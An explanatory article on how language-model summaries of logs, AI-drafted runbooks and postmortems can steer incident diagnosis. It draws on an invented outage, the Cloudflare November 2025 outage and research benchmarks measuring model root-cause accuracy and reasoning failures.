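# AI-Drafted Runbooks and Post-Incident Reviews: How Log Summaries Steer Diagnosis and What Human Review Catches

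## Incidents, logs and the places where AI now writes the text

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call to fix outages. These engineers work largely from text: the logs that machines produce as they run, repair instructions from colleagues, and reports on earlier failures. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a growing share of this text. When an alarm goes off, a model may read the logs and list the likely causes before any engineer has opened them. Models also draft the repair instructions and the report on what went wrong.

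A wrong cause at the top of such a list can use up the first half hour of an outage. If nobody corrects it, the mistake can end up in the report and then in the instructions for next time. We have no good figure for how often this happens or how often people catch it. Researchers have run few experiments on working engineers, and much of what people in the field assume about them comes from older studies of pilots, nurses and plant operators.

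### An outage at an online shop

An incident is an unplanned failure, degradation or security breach of a service that people must act on at once. In an invented example, a developer at an online shop makes a routine change to the stock database at 18:40 on a Thursday. The change accidentally deletes an index, the structure that lets the database find an item without reading the whole table. The shop is quiet, and nothing seems wrong. At 18:55 another team releases a new payment page, which works. At 19:00 a sale begins, and customers start finding they cannot pay.

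At 19:06, the engineer on call gets an alert on her phone, an automatic message that a measurement has crossed a limit. Fewer than 90% of checkouts have gone through in the past five minutes. She is now a responder, the general term for anyone working on an incident, though in a security breach the responder is more often a security analyst. She relies on telemetry, the data that a system emits about itself: logs, which are text records of events; metrics, which are numbers over time, such as orders per minute; and traces, each of which follows one request through the services that handle it.

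At 19:08 a summary appears beside the alert. A model has written it from the telemetry, and it ranks three candidate hypotheses, meaning proposed causes that nobody has yet confirmed:

1. The outside company that processes card payments is rejecting requests.
2. The new payment page has a bug.
3. The stock database is slow.

The responder starts at the top and opens the runbook for payment failures. A runbook, which some companies call a playbook or troubleshooting guide, is a set of written steps for diagnosing or repairing a known kind of failure. Following these steps, the responder moves all customers to a backup payment company, which takes until 19:25 and doesn't help. At 19:31 a colleague opens the trace of a single failed order and sees that nearly all of the time was spent waiting for the stock database. They restore the index, and by 19:50 orders are back to normal.

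The following week the team holds a post-incident review, or postmortem, a term that also covers the written account of what happened, why, and what to change. A model drafted this account from the team's chat messages. The first 23 minutes of chat after the summary arrived were all about payments, so the draft lists trouble at the payment company as a contributing cause, even though the company had none.

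### Why the logs pointed the wrong way

The shop's checkout program opens a session with the payment company, valid for ten seconds, and then sends the stock service a request to reserve the goods. With the index gone, the reservation takes fifteen seconds. By then the session has expired, so the payment company rejects the charge and the checkout program logs "payment session expired". The fault is in the database, but the error appears two programs away and mentions only payments. The database logs no error because it completed the query, although slowly.

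Repeated log lines make this worse. The checkout program retries each failed payment three times, so every customer leaves four identical lines, and 300 customers a minute leave 1,200. One fault then looks like overwhelming evidence about payments to anyone counting lines. The product recommendation service is also logging missing pictures a few hundred times an hour, as it has every day for a year. Those errors are unrelated to the outage, but neither a newcomer nor a model with no record of an ordinary day can tell that from the lines alone. Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, rates Anthropic's model as superhuman at observing logs but finds that it still struggles to tell causation from correlation.

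Large companies have the same trouble, with more data than any person could read. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes the work of Google's site reliability engineers (SREs), the staff who keep its services running. It reports that the unstructured data around those services amounts to petabytes. Software has to reduce that data before a model can process it, and may remove a line that matters. Many alerts also need no action. In a survey reported by Carrier Management (2026), 77% of on-call teams received at least ten alerts a day, and 57% said that fewer than 30% of their alerts called for any action.

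The evidence is also scattered. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) comes from the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. A dip in availability there might be due to a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad release or an alarm with the wrong threshold. The evidence for each is in different logs, which sit under a different account and are searched with a different query language, and engineers need the result of one query to choose the next. An engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) quoted by InfoQ (2026) says that sorting through this by hand "routinely takes hours". AWS sells a tool for the job, so the estimate may be high.

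Responders don't have hours, because the shop loses orders every minute and the retries put extra load on a database that is already too slow. They therefore try to stop the damage first, which they call mitigation, and leave root cause analysis, the work of finding what started the failure as distinct from its symptoms, for later. This order often works well, because a responder can undo a recent release without knowing what was wrong with it. It failed at the shop because the responder had to know roughly where the fault lay before any repair could help. A short list of possible causes two minutes after the alert is very useful to someone in her position, but it reaches her when she has the least time to test it.

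### Where the AI text comes in

Google runs two systems that do the same job as the shop's 19:08 summary. One intercepts an alert before it reaches a person and has about two minutes to search monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and maps of service dependencies. It attaches its findings to the alert, each with a link to the source data, and may add possible root causes. The other, Incident Hypothesis, gives the engineer "a single, credible lead" with steps for verifying it. Google compared incidents with and without this help in an A/B test, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it cut the average time to mitigation by 10%.

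That is a controlled comparison on real incidents, which is rare in this field, but the result is an average. Suppose a tool saves ten minutes in eight incidents out of ten and wastes 23 minutes, as at the shop, in the other two. It still saves an average of 3.4 minutes per incident, a 10% gain if the usual repair takes 34 minutes. Google does not report how often the lead was wrong or what happened when it was. In a question-and-answer session published in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs cites a conference talk for the view that bad AI predictions harm performance much more than good ones improve it. If that is right, the incidents that matter most are those where the lead was wrong, and the average does not show them.

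The responder is supposed to check the summary. This is level 1 on Google's scale of autonomy, where software monitors and investigates, and a human approves and carries out any action. The amount of checking varies in practice. In the incident that opens Somarouthu's account, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, an AI agent (a model that can run queries and other tools by itself) had put a diagnosis on the ticket, ruled out the competing hypotheses and recommended a next step. The engineer read it, weighed the decision it left open and typed one sentence. To check independently whether the agent had ruled out the other hypotheses correctly, the engineer would have had to go back to its queries and their results.

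The team that owns a service normally approves its runbooks under no pressure, often months before anyone needs them. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026), a report on a survey by the monitoring company Splunk, lists drafting runbooks among the common jobs for AI agents, alongside finding root causes and tuning alerts. Writing new code comes last, because bad code in production is a bigger problem than a bad alert threshold, which takes a minute to undo. That reasoning applies less well to runbooks, because a wrong step does no harm and shows no sign of being wrong until a responder follows it during an outage. Google's Incident Hypothesis also draws on runbooks, along with records of similar past incidents, so a mistake in an approved runbook can reach the responder again in the summary.

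Companies write post-incident reviews to learn from incidents, and the reviews shape what they fix and what they remember. For these reviews, the model works mostly from what people wrote to one another. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* describes agents at Google that follow an incident's chat rooms, video calls and tracking documents and consolidate them. Another Google assistant files the follow-up tasks, assigns them to engineers and exports the finished postmortem. The people who worked on the incident are best placed to check the text, since only they know what the chat left out. In many companies, a wider group then reviews it in a meeting.

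Google also asks engineers for a quicker check. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a record of the exact repair, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects it. These responses become part of the reference data Google uses to grade its AI agents, so a tired engineer's careless response would end up in that data too.

### Anchoring, automation bias and overreliance

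Three terms describe what can go wrong between the text and its reader, and people often use them interchangeably.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first explanation one encounters and adjusting too little when later evidence arrives. The shop's responder is anchoring if she finds no fault on the payment company's public status page at 19:12 and decides the page must be out of date.

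Automation bias is following an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. She would show it by moving every customer to the backup company based on the summary alone, or by not checking the database because the summary left it out.

Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong. The term covers the responder at 19:08 and the colleagues who approve a draft review that still mentions the payment company, whatever their reasons.

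Anchoring comes from seeing a suggestion first, so a colleague's guess at 19:08 could have had the same effect. Automation bias requires a suggestion from an automated system and a skipped check, and it can set in even after the responder has formed her own ideas. Overreliance describes only the result, so a responder who spends ten minutes on the evidence, misreads it and accepts the wrong cause has relied too much on the summary without any automation bias. These distinctions matter when choosing a remedy. Holding back the ranked list until the responder has looked at the telemetry might weaken anchoring, but it wouldn't stop a reviewer from approving drafts without checking them.

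### How common the tools are in late 2026

Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell monitoring or AI tools, so they are more reliable as rough estimates than as exact shares. The broadest is Splunk's survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries, where 62% said they frequently rely on AI agents to work out why their systems broke. A year earlier, in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 76% of developers had no plans to use AI for deployment and monitoring. The surveys asked different questions, and programmers in general spend less time on outages than Splunk's respondents do, so part of the wide gap between the results comes from who answered.

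Other figures are lower but comparable. Of the 300 IT decision-makers in Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), 47% said that AI was running in production somewhere in their systems or was core to their strategy. A vendor's survey in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* found that 39% of security teams use AI in full production for work such as incident response. Some operators have gone much further. A manager at Amazon's advertising business says that an average of 86% of tickets across nine teams there received an automated root cause analysis in April and May 2026. The statement appears on a page published by AWS, the sister company that makes the tool.

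Most organisations still want a person between the diagnosis and the repair. In the Grafana Labs survey, 85% of leaders were comfortable with AI that only investigates and 84% with AI that recommends a fix, but only 52% were comfortable with AI that carries out the whole repair alone. Comfort also depends on rank. Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), with 418 responses from July and August 2025, found that 86% of directors were comfortable with AI suggestions during an incident, compared with 64% of engineers who don't manage anyone. Only 7% of all respondents were very comfortable. Engineers may be warier because they deal with the bad suggestions themselves, though the survey cannot show that.

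Evidence is mixed on whether the tools speed up repairs. Many of Splunk's respondents reported quicker recovery, but 14% said it had become slower since agents arrived. Engineers have begun to use the term "verification tax" for the time they spend checking an agent's reasoning before they trust its answer. ITmedia's *実運用へ広がるAI活用、「SRE」にも変化* (2026) reports a survey of 919 managers at large companies, who said AI had shortened repair times by less than they had hoped. In Splunk's survey, 85% of respondents thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could reliably catch it, though that figure is their own assessment. Help Net Security reports that more than half of those surveyed have no way to measure whether their agents find the right cause.

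## A failure mistaken for an attack: Cloudflare, November 2025

Responders misdiagnosed incidents long before models wrote summaries for them. On 18 November 2025, the network of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, began returning error pages, and some of the engineers trying to repair it thought they were under attack. Axios' *Cloudflare crashed. So did your favorite internet sites* (2025) listed ChatGPT, Spotify and X among the sites that went down. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, published a report the same day, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). It describes the response in some detail and mentions no AI summary, so the outage can serve as a baseline for how experienced people make mistakes when they read the telemetry themselves.

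### How a permissions change stopped the network

Cloudflare scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. A module inside its proxy, the program every request passes through, works out the score using a file of about 60 traits. A database query rebuilds this file every few minutes, and Cloudflare copies it to all its machines at once because bots change their tactics quickly.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on that database so that users could see the details of some underlying tables. The query selected columns by table name without specifying the database, so it now returned the columns of the underlying copies as well. The file grew past the 200 traits that the module had reserved memory for, and the module's code couldn't handle a longer file. The proxy crashed, and visitors got an error page.

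The engineers were updating the database one part at a time. The query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good one otherwise, so the network could break or recover every five minutes.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:32 | Engineers start investigating, a minute after an automated test detects the problem |
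| 13:05 | Engineers route two services around the failing proxy, and errors fall |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the system from making and sending out new files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most sites recover |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

These times come from the timeline at the end of Prince's report. The main text puts the start of the failures slightly earlier, at 11:20.

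### Why an attack seemed likely

The team's first wrong lead was Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on. It was responding badly, so the engineers thought the trouble started there. They manipulated its traffic and limited accounts, which are sensible remedies for an overloaded service. But Workers KV was failing because requests to it went through the crashing proxy. As with the payment errors at the online shop, the most visible symptom was in a different part of the system from the fault.

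The other theory was a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which thousands of machines flood a target with traffic. The network kept recovering and then failing, which Prince calls very unusual for an internal error. Then Cloudflare's status page, where customers check whether its services are working, also went down. That page runs entirely on outside infrastructure, so some of the team suspected that an attacker was targeting both.

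In the incident chat room, people worried that this was another attack by Aisuru, a network of about 500,000 hijacked devices such as routers and cameras. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) reports an average of 11 very large Aisuru attacks a day for the year. The day before the outage, Paganini's *Microsoft mitigated the largest cloud DDoS ever recorded, 15.7 Tbps* (2025) had reported an Aisuru attack on Microsoft's cloud.

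Those figures measure how often Aisuru attacked, but the responders needed to know how often an attack brings down the network. According to Cloudflare, its defences had stopped more than 3,300 of these attacks that year without human help. Prince writes that no other outage in over six years had stopped most of the company's core traffic. A successful attack on this scale would therefore have been extraordinary, even though an attack on any given day was close to certain. The typical Aisuru attack also stays at its peak for only 30 to 70 seconds, and this outage lasted for hours.

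Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post by the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein, treats the suspicion of an attack as reasonable. Hochstein has often seen colleagues ask "Is it DDOS?" when errors surge unexpectedly. Good operators often diagnose a failure quickly because its graph resembles one they saw recently, but the same habit misleads them when a new kind of failure resembles a familiar one. Hochstein adds that intermittent symptoms are generally much harder to diagnose than stable ones.

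Around 13:30 UTC, minutes before the team settled on the file as the cause, Cloudflare also told the public that it had seen "a spike in unusual traffic" to one of its services. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cloudflare outage impacts X, ChatGPT, Spotify, and other websites* (2025) quotes the statement.

### What changed their minds

Prince does not say which evidence ended the attack theory, but two events in the report would have weakened it. At 13:05 the engineers made Workers KV and Access, a login service, bypass the new version of the proxy, and errors in both fell, which suggested that the proxy was at fault. At some stage the update also reached every part of the database, so every new file was bad. The network then stopped recovering and stayed down, which is much more like an internal fault than an attack.

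The wrong theory accounts for only part of the delay. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025 post mortem* (2025), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a reader asked why the repair had taken so long. "Because we initially thought it was an attack," Prince replied, adding that the team then had no way to insert a good file into the queue and had to restart programs on many machines. According to the timeline, engineers investigated for two hours and five minutes before they were confident of the cause, and needed another 53 minutes to get most sites working. They spent some of those two hours on Workers KV, so nobody outside the company can say how much time they lost to the attack theory.

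In the same discussion, Prince said that Cloudflare didn't know why the status page had failed but suspected a big rise in load. If so, the page probably went down because so many people were checking it. The outage would then have caused the failure, though the report calls it a coincidence. Any outage of that size might have done the same, whether or not an attack was behind it.

Prince also said that he and two colleagues wrote the report that evening from a timeline the technical team had put together. As they wrote, they asked the engineers new questions in the shared draft, including how a permissions change could affect a query's results.

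### Models and a harmless surge of traffic

Language models made a related mistake in an experiment described in *AIOps for Reliability* (Szandała, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Computational Science. Szandała used chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking a system to see how it behaves, on a small online shop with three application servers, a cache and a database with a live copy. Seven of the eight scenarios were real problems, such as a dead database, a slow network or a release with a memory leak. In the eighth, the shop merely got a lot of visitors, as it might during a promotion.

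The scenarios set off 50 alerts. For each one, three models and a team of site reliability engineers received the previous five minutes of metrics, without any logs, and had to name the root cause in one sentence. They then repeated the task with a list of the eight possible causes to choose from. The paper calls this second version "few-shot", which normally means that the prompt includes worked examples, but here the prompt added only the list.

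| | Correct without the list | Correct with the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 44% | 60% |
| Engineers | 62% | 82% |

The engineers' lead over Gemini without the list was only two of the 50 alerts, or four percentage points. The list helped the engineers more than it helped any of the models. But it always contained the right answer, which on-call engineers can't count on in practice.

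The harmless surge produced six of the alerts. Without the list, the three models got none of them right in 18 attempts, and the engineers got two out of six. With the list, each model and the engineers got four out of six. Szandała writes in the abstract that the models often mistook harmless spikes for security threats, but reports in the results section that Gemini and Mistral "occasionally" suggested a DDoS attack. GPT-4o avoided such explanations, which Szandała attributes to the wording of the prompt. In the detailed results, half of the 18 wrong answers blamed a slow network, and only five fell outside the eight categories, where one would expect to find an attack. These results better support the conclusion that the models assumed something was broken. The prompt encouraged that assumption by asking for the root cause of an alert and describing the incidents as artificially introduced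 problems.

All three models are now several generations old, and their scores are only of historical interest. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that language models in simple set-ups now diagnose better than agents designed specifically for root cause analysis. The engineers' method of telling a surge from a slow network is more useful today. They checked how far the copy of the database lagged behind the original, because that lag jumps when the network is slow but stays roughly the same when extra visitors arrive. Error rates and response times can rise in both cases, so they help little in telling the two apart.

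### Counting one clue four times

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence, shows how much a clue like this should shift the odds between two explanations. For each clue, the rule multiplies the odds by how often the clue appears under the first explanation, divided by how often it appears under the second.

The numbers in this example are invented. A responder is deciding whether she is dealing with an attack or a configuration fault. Before looking at any telemetry, she thinks an attack is half as likely as a configuration fault, so her odds of an attack are 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

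She first learns that services are failing, recovering and failing again. Suppose this pattern occurs in 60% of outages caused by attacks and 30% of those caused by configuration faults. The ratio is 2, so her odds of an attack become 1/2 × 2 = 1, or an even chance.

Then she learns that the network links into the data centres are not congested. Suppose this is true in 10% of attacks and 80% of configuration faults, whether or not services are failing and recovering. The ratio is 1/8, so her odds of an attack fall to 1 to 8, or an 11% chance.

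Now suppose she gets the first clue from a summary that lists it as four findings: intermittent errors in Workers KV, intermittent login failures in Access, intermittent failures of Turnstile (Cloudflare's test for whether a visitor is human) and intermittent trouble logging in to the customer dashboard. If she treats them as separate pieces of evidence, she doubles the odds four times:

1/2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/8 = 1

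The same telemetry now gives a 50% chance of an attack instead of 11%. If the summary also leaves out the clear network links, her odds of an attack rise to 8 to 1, or 89%.

The mistake is in the last three doublings. The ratio for the second finding should compare how likely Access is to fail in an attack with how likely it is to fail in a configuration fault, given in both cases that Workers KV is already failing. Both services depend on the core proxy, so once the proxy is crashing, Access will almost certainly fail whatever caused the crash. The ratio is therefore about 1, and the odds should stay about the same. The failed status page should be treated similarly if worried customers overloaded it.

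Nobody does these sums during an outage. An engineer who knows the system well will discount some of the repetition, but a newcomer reading four bullet points may not. Repetition exaggerates the evidence for whichever diagnosis the original clue favoured, so it can make people too sure even of a correct one. The same arithmetic applies to a model that reads the logs, separately from any tendency it has to anchor on its first guess.

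### What a useful summary would have contained

A useful summary of this incident would first have grouped the errors in Workers KV, Access, Turnstile and the dashboard, and noted that they all trace back to the core proxy. That requires an up-to-date map of which services depend on which. Google's alert tool already searches such a map.

It would also have needed evidence to distinguish an attack from an internal fault, and some of this was visible from outside the company. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from Cisco's network-monitoring firm ThousandEyes, found no packet loss or unusual delay on the routes to Cloudflare. Requests were reaching the servers, which returned errors. This does not rule out an attack, because a flood of ordinary-looking page requests can exhaust servers without clogging the network. But the failures were concentrated among sites that used bot management,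 and the parts of the page that normally challenge a suspected bot were missing. ThousandEyes interprets that as a component failing during startup. Inside Cloudflare, the logs contained a crash message from the new proxy, and customers still on the old version weren't getting error pages.

The timing of the failures was the most useful clue, but also the easiest to misread. ThousandEyes saw the same test succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. These intermittent failures made the responders suspect an attack. Comparing them with a schedule of automatic jobs shows that their five-minute rhythm matches the rebuilding of the bot file. The summary would also have had to include the database permissions change made at 11:05, 23 minutes before the first errors. A search limited to recent proxy releases would have missed that change.

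This list is much easier to write now that the cause is known. On the day, the permissions change was presumably one of many, and a summary that named them all would have been little help. The public record doesn't show whether a model would have picked out the right one. Even without identifying that change, a summary could have suggested testing the configuration theory by giving one machine an older copy of the file and seeing whether it recovered. Cloudflare's engineers finished testing the older file at 14:24, and six minutes later most of the network was working again.

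## How models turn noisy alerts into ranked causes: the Waterloo experiment and CloudIR-Bench

Cloudflare's engineers chose which graphs and error messages to look at, but a model that summarises an incident often has to start from what other software has selected. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waterloo in Canada reduced the telemetry of two test systems to a list of alerts, gave the list to six language models and asked each for the three most likely causes.

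They measured the effect of missing a whole type of telemetry, but not how much is lost at each step of the cutting. Reasoning through the same steps for the online shop's outage gives an idea of the loss, but not a measurement of it.

### From telemetry to a list of alerts

The researchers first ran the logs through Drain, a program that groups lines by wording and separates the fixed part of each message (the template) from the parts that change, such as an order number. They kept templates that had the level ERROR or appeared rarely. At the shop, this rule keeps "payment session expired" but drops the database's record of a query that finished after fifteen seconds, because databases finish queries all day and don't log them as errors. The rule favours causes in programs that report errors over causes in programs that are only slow.

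Rare lines can mislead too. The new payment page writes its start-up message once, at 18:55, so the message stays on the list and supports the theory that the page has a bug. The index deletion is just as rare, but it helps only if the database logged it and the search goes back to 18:40.

Next, the software keeps only the first occurrence of each frequent message in each component. The shop's 1,200 payment errors a minute become one line. This guards against counting one clue many times, but it also hides how common each error is. The recommendation service's missing pictures become one error line too, so a harmless, year-old fault looks as serious as the one stopping sales. The same rule would hide the five-minute rhythm of Cloudflare's failures, which matched an automatic job. It would also hide patterns in the changing parts of a message. If every failed order contained goods from one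 warehouse, the remaining line would still show only one order. People outside a company can influence some of the text in its logs, so a line isn't trustworthy just because the company's own software recorded it.

For metrics, the researchers used the three-sigma rule, which raises an alert when a reading is more than three standard deviations (σ, a measure of the metric's usual spread) above or below the metric's mean over some period. Suppose the shop's database takes 40 milliseconds to answer on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The upper limit is then 70 milliseconds, so a fifteen-second query sets off an alert and the true location of the fault gets onto the list. But the alert records only that the metric went up, so a 75-millisecond query would produce the same alert.

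The rule also produces false alarms. If readings follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance, so a system that reads 1,000 metrics every minute gets nearly three false alarms a minute. A component with many metrics gets more of these than a component with few, and may look suspicious for that reason alone. The rule can also miss slow faults, because their own readings raise the mean and widen the spread. If the period has only ten readings and includes the failure, no single reading can exceed the limit, however large it is.

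The researchers ran traces through an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that end up alone after only a few splits. They applied it to the response times and status codes of each pair of services that call one another. Divided into pairs, the trace that revealed the fault at the shop becomes a list of three slow calls (website to checkout program, checkout to stock service, and stock service to database) and a payment error. The list no longer shows that the slow calls are all the same wait, measured in different places. Services in the middle of long chains of calls look the most suspicious.

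The software then merges everything into one list, sorted by time or grouped by component. Sorting by time encourages a reader to blame whatever came first. Grouping draws attention to the component with the most alerts, which at the shop would probably be the checkout program. In the experiment, neither arrangement was better overall, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

Along with the alerts, the model can use a map showing which services call each other and which machines they run on. The researchers built the map by hand from documentation and configuration files, so it is only as current as those files. The instructions state that a single component has a fault of a type on a supplied list. The model must name the three most likely faults in order, giving each a location, a type, a justification and the path by which it spread. The model therefore cannot report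 two faults at once, or attribute the alerts to a harmless rush of customers like the one in Szandała's experiment.

### The models against random guessing

The telemetry came from two public datasets, recorded while people deliberately broke small test systems. One system, MicroSS, has 24 components on the map and five types of fault. The other, an online shop called Online Boutique, has 60 components and 15 types of fault. Together, the two datasets supplied 300 faults.

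All six models were open ones that a company can run on its own machines, and they ranged from 3 billion to 104 billion parameters. The models worked in three ways. In a single pass, the model received all the alerts and the whole map and answered at once. In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and looking something up. In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote an investigation plan first and revised it along the way. One model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, could not use the look-up tools and ran only in a single pass. The experiment also varied the layout of the alerts and the map and repeated runs with some telemetry removed, for a total of 48,000 runs and 228 days of computing time.

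The researchers scored the answers by top-k accuracy:

A@k = (1/|S|) × Σ hit(s, k)

Here S is the set of faults, |S| is the number of faults, and hit(s, k) is 1 if the true cause of fault s is among the model's first k hypotheses and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all the faults in S. A list scores the same wherever the true cause appears in the first k places, so top-3 accuracy reflects how useful a list is to a reader who has time to check all three hypotheses. The shop's 19:08 summary listed the slow database third, so it would count as a success at k = 3, even though it delayed the responder by 23 minutes.

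A hypothesis counted as fully correct only if both the location and the type of fault were right. These are some of the results:

| Model and workflow | MicroSS, top 1 | MicroSS, top 3 | Online Boutique, top 1 | Online Boutique, top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (32B), single pass | 31% | 36% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 3 (32B), ReAct | 29% | 35% | 3.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 3 (32B), Plan-and-Execute | 24% | 30% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
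| Llama 3.3 (70B), single pass | 25% | 29% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), Plan-and-Execute | 1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Random guessing | 2% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The larger Qwen model did best in every workflow. It did far better than chance on both systems, but on Online Boutique it still missed the true cause in more than nine runs out of ten. The smallest model did worse than chance when it had to plan, largely because 77% of its attempts ended in errors such as endless replanning. Letting models investigate for themselves did not reliably make them more accurate, but it did help the stronger ones trace a path that existed on the map. On MicroSS, Llama 3.3 did this in 61% of single-pass runs and 78% of Plan-and-Execute runs. A responder might well find an answer with a valid path more convincing, even when the path starts from the wrong fault.

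Scores for the type of fault alone are higher, but not always better than guessing. On MicroSS, the larger Qwen model reached only 51% in a single pass, while three different random guesses among the five types would succeed 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a model can list the same type of fault in three different components, which leaves it with only one guess about the type.

When the researchers left out metrics, the models found the right location less often, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, the models were worse at naming the fault type, by up to 13 points. Removing traces often improved the answers, raising the share of fully correct hypotheses by up to 7 points and the share of valid paths by up to 28.

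A trace did solve the case at the shop, but the colleague there opened one trace of one failed order, with all its timings in sequence. The models received a large, noisy batch of alerts about pairs of services. Riddell and colleagues observed that the models focused on which services called which and overlooked other connections, such as two services sharing a machine. The finding is a reason to improve how software condenses traces before a model reads them, but it doesn't show that a model would do badly with a single well-chosen trace.

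### Sixteen reasoning failures

The researchers also read samples of the models' written reasoning and tool use, and refined a list of recurring mistakes over seven rounds.

| Failure | What the model does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert or log line that isn't there | General |
| Temporal misordering | Names a cause that came after its effect | General |
| Spurious causal attribution | Claims a causal link that neither the alerts nor the map supports | General |
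| Evidential insufficiency | Relies on real evidence that is too weak for the claim | General |
| Anchoring | Settles early on one explanation and neglects the others | General |
| Invalid inference | Commits a logical fallacy, such as declaring a whole service down after one error | General |
| Internal contradiction | Makes two statements that can't both be true | General |
| Metric interpretation error | Misreads a metric, for example taking falling memory use for a memory leak | Diagnostic |
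| Confused provenance | Blames the component that reported the symptom | Diagnostic |
| Unjustified specificity | Blames one copy of a service when the evidence concerns all of them | Diagnostic |
| Arbitrary evidence selection | Follows some alerts for no clear reason and passes over earlier or more frequent ones | Diagnostic |
| Failure to update belief | Keeps a claim after later evidence contradicts it | Procedural |
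| Simulation | Makes up the result of a look-up and treats it as fact | Procedural |
| Excessive speculation | Theorises at length when it could check | Procedural |
| Repetition | Repeats the same plan without making progress | Procedural |
| Arithmetic error | Gets a calculation wrong | Procedural |

Another model, GPT-5, then checked 3,073 runs for these failures and found four to six in an average run. The four most clearly associated with wrong answers were anchoring, repetition, arbitrary evidence selection and failure to update belief. For each of these, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower in runs with the failure than in runs without it, a relative difference of at least 45%.

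GPT-5 was instructed to mark anchoring when a model considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives, or planned several checks and dropped them without good reason. These criteria concern how widely the model searched. Anchoring usually also means adjusting too little to new evidence, but that is closer to a separate error on the list, failure to update belief. Both errors predicted wrong answers.

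It is less certain whether these failures caused the wrong answers. A difficult fault might make a model both more likely to fix on one idea and more likely to be wrong. The marking instructions also refer to the true cause as background, so GPT-5 was apparently given the correct answer when it looked for mistakes. The instructions warned against marking a failure merely because an answer was wrong, but people find it hard to ignore a known outcome, and a model's verdicts may be biased in the same way. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the verdicts and agreed closely, which suggests that the labels made sense to them but doesn't rule out this bias.

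Two failures, confused provenance and evidential insufficiency, were more common in runs that got the answer right. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to give three hypotheses. A run counted as correct if any hypothesis was right, and as flawed if any was flawed. Models that had one good explanation often added a second and third based on poor evidence to complete the list.

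The extra hypotheses seldom helped. On MicroSS, the larger Qwen model's first answer in a single pass was wrong in 69% of runs. Its second or third answer supplied the true cause in only 5% of runs, or about one in fourteen of those where the first was wrong. A responder who sees three numbered causes in the same format cannot tell that the model added the last two because the instructions asked for them. A tool could let the model stop at one, or state what evidence would count against each hypothesis.

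### Why a wrong cause can score well

The Waterloo researchers could grade each answer as right or wrong because they knew exactly which component had failed. Explanations of real incidents are harder to grade. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause, had GPT-4.1 condense the rest, and asked eight models to explain each incident from its title and the condensed text, without any telemetry.

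The researchers first compared each answer with the company's own account using standard measures of text similarity. One of these, BERTScore, converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context, matches each list to the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. All eight models had respectable-looking scores, between 77 and 82 out of 100, on the incidents from each of the five cloud systems.

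People then checked 375 of the proposed causes, 125 from each of three models. Only 99 (26.4%) were right, and just seven of those matched the company's account precisely. GPT-4.1 got 34 right, the smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 got 33, and Qwen 3 got 32.

An incident at Google in July 2022 shows how the two results fit together. For five and a half hours, customers could not attach files to their support cases. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads requests across servers. The model's answer was that file uploads had failed, probably because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". This answer scored well even though it was wrong and too vague to help much.

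Tran and colleagues explain that root causes often take the form "A due to B", where A is what customers noticed and B is what went wrong. The incident summary gives the model A, so the model can match much of the official wording by repeating A in good technical English and adding a plausible B.

Naming the wrong cause may lower the score only a little, as in this invented example. Suppose the official account has 20 words. Twelve describe the failed uploads, and the model's answer matches them with an average similarity of 0.90. The other eight name the cause, and the model's wrong cause matches them at 0.65 because both are about servers. The score is the average over all 20 words, (12 × 0.90 + 8 × 0.65) / 20 = 0.80. If the model had named the right cause and matched those eight words at 0.90 too, the score would have been 0.90.

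People who read AI summaries during an outage might make a similar mistake. A responder can see at once that A is true, because A triggered the alert, and may then trust the whole sentence. This is a guess, because CloudIR-Bench tested scoring methods, not readers.

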